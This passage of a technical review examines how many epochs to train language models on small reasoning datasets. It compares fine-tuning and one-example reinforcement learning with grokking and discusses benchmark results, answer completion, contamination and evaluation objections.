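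They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table gives average scores across the three tests, always after 51,200 updates:

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicts correctly | Olmo3-7B score | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-4B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
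| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200, depending on the test. Nearly all of that gain had appeared by 16 epochs, when the model had almost memorized its training tokens. More repetition made both Qwen models worse. Qwen3-4B memorized fastest, and its score fell from 29% at 8 epochs to 12% at 128.

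More distinct examples still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. In a separate experiment with mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B scored 26% after 16 epochs on 400 solutions and 36% after 16 epochs on 1,600.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Training for eight epochs on about 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one epoch on about 20,000. Both runs used 640 updates of 32 examples each. Eight epochs on all 20,000 scored highest, at 66.0%, but used eight times as many examples per update.

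### How this differs from grokking

| | Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Kopiczko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained |
| Weight decay | Strong | None |
| As the model fits its training set | Held-out loss stays high | Test scores rise |
| After it has fitted the training set | Held-out loss drops, thousands of epochs later | Test scores level off or fall |
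| Final loss on held-out examples of the training task | Close to zero | Higher than after one epoch |

In fine-tuning, the improvement accompanies memorization and stops when memorization is complete. In grokking, it comes long afterwards.

The last row of the table is the most direct comparison of the two. Unlike a network that groks, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting held-out solutions. The test scores measure only whether the final answer is correct, so they can rise even as the model gets worse at predicting how another model would word its reasoning.

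*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch in open-ended writing. Models fine-tuned to near-zero loss on a small set of texts wrote more varied long passages, which people preferred. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) showed that making a model's predictions more confident doesn't by itself reproduce the gain in variety.

The fine-tuning results can't rule out a later improvement. Each row of scores comes from separate runs on different numbers of examples, so the table doesn't follow one model through training. The longest runs lasted 256 epochs, only about eight times as long as it took to memorize the training data fully. In Power and colleagues' best-known run, held-out accuracy took about a thousand times as long to rise as training accuracy did.

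### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the gain may come from models learning to finish their answers. Kopiczko and colleagues cut answers off at 30,000 tokens, and a model gets no credit for a question if it hasn't reached a final answer by then. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32.

A breakdown of its GPQA answers, from an evaluation with slightly higher scores than the main one, supports this explanation:

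| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct among finished answers | Correct among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Accuracy among finished answers barely changed, so the overall score rose because the model finished more answers. GPQA questions have four options, so if the one-epoch model had guessed whenever it ran out of space, it would have scored about 31%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap.

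But the model's reasoning may also have improved. After one epoch, it probably finished mostly the easier questions, so keeping the same accuracy while finishing nearly all the questions could be real progress. Guessing can't explain the gains on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. A better test would make the one-epoch model stop and answer, then compare both models on the same questions.

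It isn't obvious why repetition would teach a model to finish its answers, since every run in the main comparison trained on 51,200 endings. Ren and colleagues found that models early in fine-tuning often wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths, and that answers became shorter as accuracy improved. Failing to finish may therefore be a sign that the model has only partly learned this style of reasoning. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* uses the share of cut-off answers to judge whether a model needs more fine-tuning.

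Whether the training solutions are correct seems to matter less. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, though the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems.

The learning rate is less likely to explain the advantage. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the rate that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 examples and used it for every other run, which should favour the single pass. The learning rate could explain part of the decline at high epoch counts, because a good rate for one pass may be too high for 128. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training for 16 epochs did no broad damage with the usual shrinking learning rate, but performance fell on most tests when they doubled the rate and kept it constant.

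### A cost that appears later

Repetition can also make a model more fragile. Sheikh fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the model's own correct solutions, using the same number of updates:

- One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each.
- Another trained on 4,480 solutions once each.
- The last trained on the same 579 problems as the first, but with a new solution each time.

All three copies then solved about 95% of the test problems. After another epoch of training on everyday instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. The last copy had practised the same few problems as the one that fell, so repeating the exact texts must have caused the drop.

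The lost ability was still in the model, since five updates on reasoning restored nearly all of it after a harsher version of the later training. The loss varied almost fivefold between runs, and it depended on continuing to train the same small set of added weights. When Sheikh merged these weights into the model and began training a new set, the extra epoch did no harm.

Scores right after fine-tuning can be misleading. *Solvent* (2026), a study of planning chemical syntheses, found that fine-tuning for three epochs initially gave better results than fine-tuning for one. After reinforcement learning, the one-epoch model scored higher, with 53.4% against 47.4% for the three-epoch model.

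### Reinforcement learning from a single problem

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem, rewarding only correct final answers. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

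Training on a problem about wind pressure on a sail worked about as well, even though the problem's official answer is slightly wrong. The model wrote 1,024 answers to it at every step. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million answers, its answers to this problem began to mix correct working with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems remained readable.

Training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The average score on six mathematics tests rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when training on the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when training on the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this "post-saturation generalization".

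These late gains are surprising because the method compares answers within groups of eight. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ its standard deviation. If all eight answers are correct, none is better than average and the group provides no signal. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups still contain a mistake, or roughly 10 of the 128 groups in each step. The signal is therefore weak but not zero. Wang and colleagues also used a term that encourages varied answers, and without it the sail run improved little after step 150.

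They distinguish their result from grokking because weight decay made almost no difference. That is weak evidence, since networks can grok without weight decay. A clearer difference is that test scores were already rising while the model learned its training problem. The model also kept training on newly written answers, so only the question was repeated, as in Sheikh's runs with a new solution each time.

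### Replications and objections

Part of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only the term that encourages varied answers, 20 training steps raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%, nearly three quarters of the gain from the geometry problem. They acknowledge that for some training problems, most of the improvement may come from fixing the format of the answers.

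Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardized evaluations did. Better prompts and settings could therefore produce some of the reported gains without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise found that the official chat format substantially lowers the scores of the base Qwen models.

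The test problems may also have been in Qwen's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Even random rewards raised this Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, while Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. According to the review, the cause of these gains is unsettled.

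Later experiments confirm that training on a few problems can produce large gains, but they provide less evidence that test scores keep improving late in training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight problems. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points before the training reward levelled off and by at most 1.5 points afterwards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) used a larger training set and found that success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% between epochs 5 and 20, while the test score stayed at about 72%.

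### Why the starting point matters

Nanda and colleagues' network started with random weights, so it must have learned the rule for modular addition from its small training set. A pretrained language model has already trained on a lot of mathematics. One problem about a sail can't contain the methods needed for hundreds of others, so most of the improvement must come from abilities the model already had.

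Sheikh's main experiment shows how this can happen. The base model solved 94.7% of the test problems when it was made to reason first, but otherwise it reasoned in only 39% of its answers. Fine-tuning raised that share to 100% and barely changed the model's accuracy when it reasoned.

If small datasets mostly bring out existing abilities, they should fail where the model has none. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this with one training example:

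| Model and test | Before training | One example | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar logic puzzles | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |

At first the models never solved the chosen logic puzzle, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles. The models improved on puzzles of the same type but not on others. Contamination can't fully explain the successes, because training on one example also helped on a set of tasks that the models already handled fairly well and showed no sign of having memorized.

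Llama models had quickly learned to solve their few training problems but generalized poorly. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters extra pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuned it on explicit reasoning. After that, it could generalize from a small number of problems. A model's starting point also matters in grokking. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed the delay before generalization by giving a network embeddings learned by a weaker model.

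Repetition may not help when the skill is new to the model. Sheikh taught Qwen3.5-9B to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it initially solved only 0.2% of the time within the length limit. With the same number of updates, the model reached 66.3% when it trained on each solution once, but only 37.9% when it repeated a small set. This is a single synthetic task, and Charton and Kempe found that repetition helped on some arithmetic tasks when training from scratch.
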